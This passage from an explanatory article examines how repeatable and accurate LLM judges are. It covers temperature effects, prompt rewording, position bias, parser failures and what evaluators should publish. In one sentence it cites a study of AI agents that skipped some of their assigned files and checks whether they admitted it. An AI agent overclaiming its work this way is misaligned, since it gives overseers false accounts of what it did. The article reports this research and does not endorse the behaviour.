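A perfectly repeatable judge wouldn't have settled the close rankings either. With Gemini, four to six of the nine gaps between neighboring systems were too small to be statistically reliable, depending on the benchmark. Ayyagari attributes this mainly to the limited number of prompts in each benchmark, which running the judge again on the same prompts cannot fix.

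Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini at temperature 1, the default setting. For each of 29 tasks, the judges compared two good answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority verdict. The rate was at most 4% on half of the tasks for GPT-4o mini and at most 6% on half for GPT-4.1 mini, but it was above 20% on eight tasks for each judge. At temperature 0, the average rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

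Yagubyan describes these as repeated identical evaluations, but the order of the two answers varied at random between trials. The order may have caused some of the changes, which would make the judges look more random than they are. The answers were also deliberately close in quality, so this was a stress test, and its results don't estimate how random the judges would be on a typical benchmark.

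Ayyagari's and Yagubyan's percentages are not directly comparable, because Yagubyan counts verdicts that go against the majority and Ayyagari counts pairs of verdicts that disagree. If a judge prefers answer A in nine runs out of ten, Yagubyan's measure gives 10%. Ayyagari's gives 20%, because the odd verdict disagrees with each of the other nine, so nine of the 45 possible pairs disagree.

A majority vote over several runs makes verdicts steadier. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the majority of all 50 trials 86.6% of the time. Three votes raised this to about 90%, and it took 11 to reach 95%. The two judges' majority verdicts over 50 trials still differed on seven of the 29 tasks, so more votes would not have made the judges agree.

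Other judges need less repetition. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to decide whether AI agents that had skipped some of their assigned files admitted it. The judge assessed each of 774 cases eight times and gave the same verdict every time in 91.1% of them. Resampling the verdicts changed each of the study's main rates by less than one percentage point, so a single run would have been enough for its conclusions.

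Repeating requests over a short period can miss slower changes. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge called JEV changed none of its decisions in 96 repeated requests, but seven of its 350 decisions on another test changed between two rounds of data collection. The number of correct decisions changed by only one, so comparing only the accuracy figures would have missed most of the changes.

Small changes to a judge's prompt can affect its decisions more than rerunning the same prompt does. JEV changed four of 48 decisions when the researchers reworded the criteria. In Yagubyan's study, a new prompt with the same meaning changed the majority winner in five of 20 cases. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges and found that rewording reduced agreement more than repetition alone did on all four of its tasks. A paper that only summarizes its judge prompt therefore doesn't give others enough information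 to repeat the evaluation.

The parser and the limit on reply length can also change the results. In an early test by Ayyagari, the parser could not read about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies because they hit the 4,096-token limit before reaching a verdict. Ayyagari attributes this to an unusually small reasoning allowance, which seems to have led the model to repeat itself. After Ayyagari required replies in a fixed data format, at least 99.8% of the verdicts were valid for every judge and benchmark. If a program drops unreadable replies without reporting it, two runs with the same settings can average over different items.

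### Stable scores can still be wrong

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* tested two open-weight judges on a local machine. Each judge scored the same 300 answers from GPT-2, a small early language model, three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people rated the same answers.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Pearson's r with the average human rating | 0.275 | 0.340 |
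| Average error in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average overrating in points | 23.0 | 9.5 |

Llama was the more repeatable judge, but its scores were much further from the human ratings. The difference between the two correlations could be due to chance, because their confidence intervals overlap widely, but the difference in average error is clear. Disagreement among the human raters can't explain the errors, since their ratings had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another.

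GPT-2 probably wrote mostly poor answers, and a narrow range of quality lowers correlations, so these judges might achieve a higher r on a more varied set. A higher r would not make up for Llama overrating the answers by 23 points on average. The 97.3% is hard to interpret because the paper does not report the judges' temperature, and at temperature 0 that figure would be unremarkable.

Norman and colleagues found a similar problem in a much larger study, with 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments at temperature 0. They measured test-retest reliability, which is a judge's agreement with itself over three to five runs. They also showed the judges each pair of answers in both orders to measure position bias, which is how far the first answer's share of wins is from 50%. Before testing the newest models, they predicted that at least one judge would have a reliability above 0.95 and a position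 bias above 0.10. Two of the 16 judges that took both tests, Qwen3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, exceeded both thresholds. The table compares them with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its last column comes from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, and the other two columns come from MT-Bench.

| Judge | Test-retest reliability | Position bias | Kappa with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.289 |
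| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.578 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 0.841 |

The open-weight Qwen3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study, but it had a position bias. Excluding ties, answers in one position won about 69% of the time, although every answer appeared equally often in both. Its kappa on JudgeBench was also the third lowest of the 21 judges. A judge can be repeatable despite such flaws, since one that always picked the first answer would have perfect test-retest reliability.

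A judge that did well on one benchmark did not always do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench and the second-lowest on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend testing a judge on at least two different kinds of benchmark. They also recommend running it at least three times with stored replies turned off, because a service that returns a stored reply makes any judge look perfectly consistent.

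Their most prominent finding is less convincing. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of comparisons, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third, but at that level 83% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.75. They excluded comparisons that people had called ties from the percentages. If they included ties in the kappas, as seems likely, that would explain much of the gap.

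### What to publish

Some papers name their judge only as "ChatGPT" or leave out its settings. *LLJ Cards* is a good starting point for reporting these details. Its 45 questions cover the model's version and size, the date of access, the sampling parameters, the full prompt and how the final score is calculated from the reply. For an open-weight judge, researchers should also report the exact weight revision, precision, chat template, inference software and hardware.

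These settings let others run the judge again if it still exists. *LLJ Cards* does not explicitly ask for the outputs that the judge scored or for the judge's raw replies, but researchers should publish both.

With the raw replies, others can check the parser, look for verdicts that contradict the judge's reasoning, or calculate a different coefficient, all without calling the judge again. They can do this even after the owner of a closed judge has shut it down. Norman and colleagues plan to release every verdict with the judge's reasoning and raw response so that others can recalculate their results.

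The scored outputs are even more useful to save, because a later judge can score them again. Suppose a leaderboard from 2026 lists 20 systems scored by GPT-4.1, and a researcher wants to add a new system in 2028. GPT-4.1 will no longer be generally available, and many of the 20 systems will probably be gone too. With only the saved scores, the researcher has to find a substitute judge that reproduces GPT-4.1's scoring. But if the leaderboard's owners also saved the outputs, the researcher can score all 21 systems with one new judge. That judge still has to be valid, but it doesn't need to match GPT-4.1, because it produces every score in the new table.

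Saved outputs also make it easier to find out why a score changed. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) re-scored saved answers to 72 questions with a dated GPT-4o snapshot at temperature 0. The judge had earlier marked one answer correct, but it marked the same answer incorrect in all three new runs. Since the answer was the same, the change had to come from the judging. If the researchers had generated new answers, they could not have told whether the judge or the system had changed. They call this judge drift, but the verdict on the same question had also changed in another re-scoring, so it may just be a borderline case.

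Storing the outputs takes little space. A system's 805 answers on AlpacaEval would take up less than 2 MB at 2,000 characters each. Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle. A hospital can't publish answers that contain patient records, but it can archive them internally and re-score them later.
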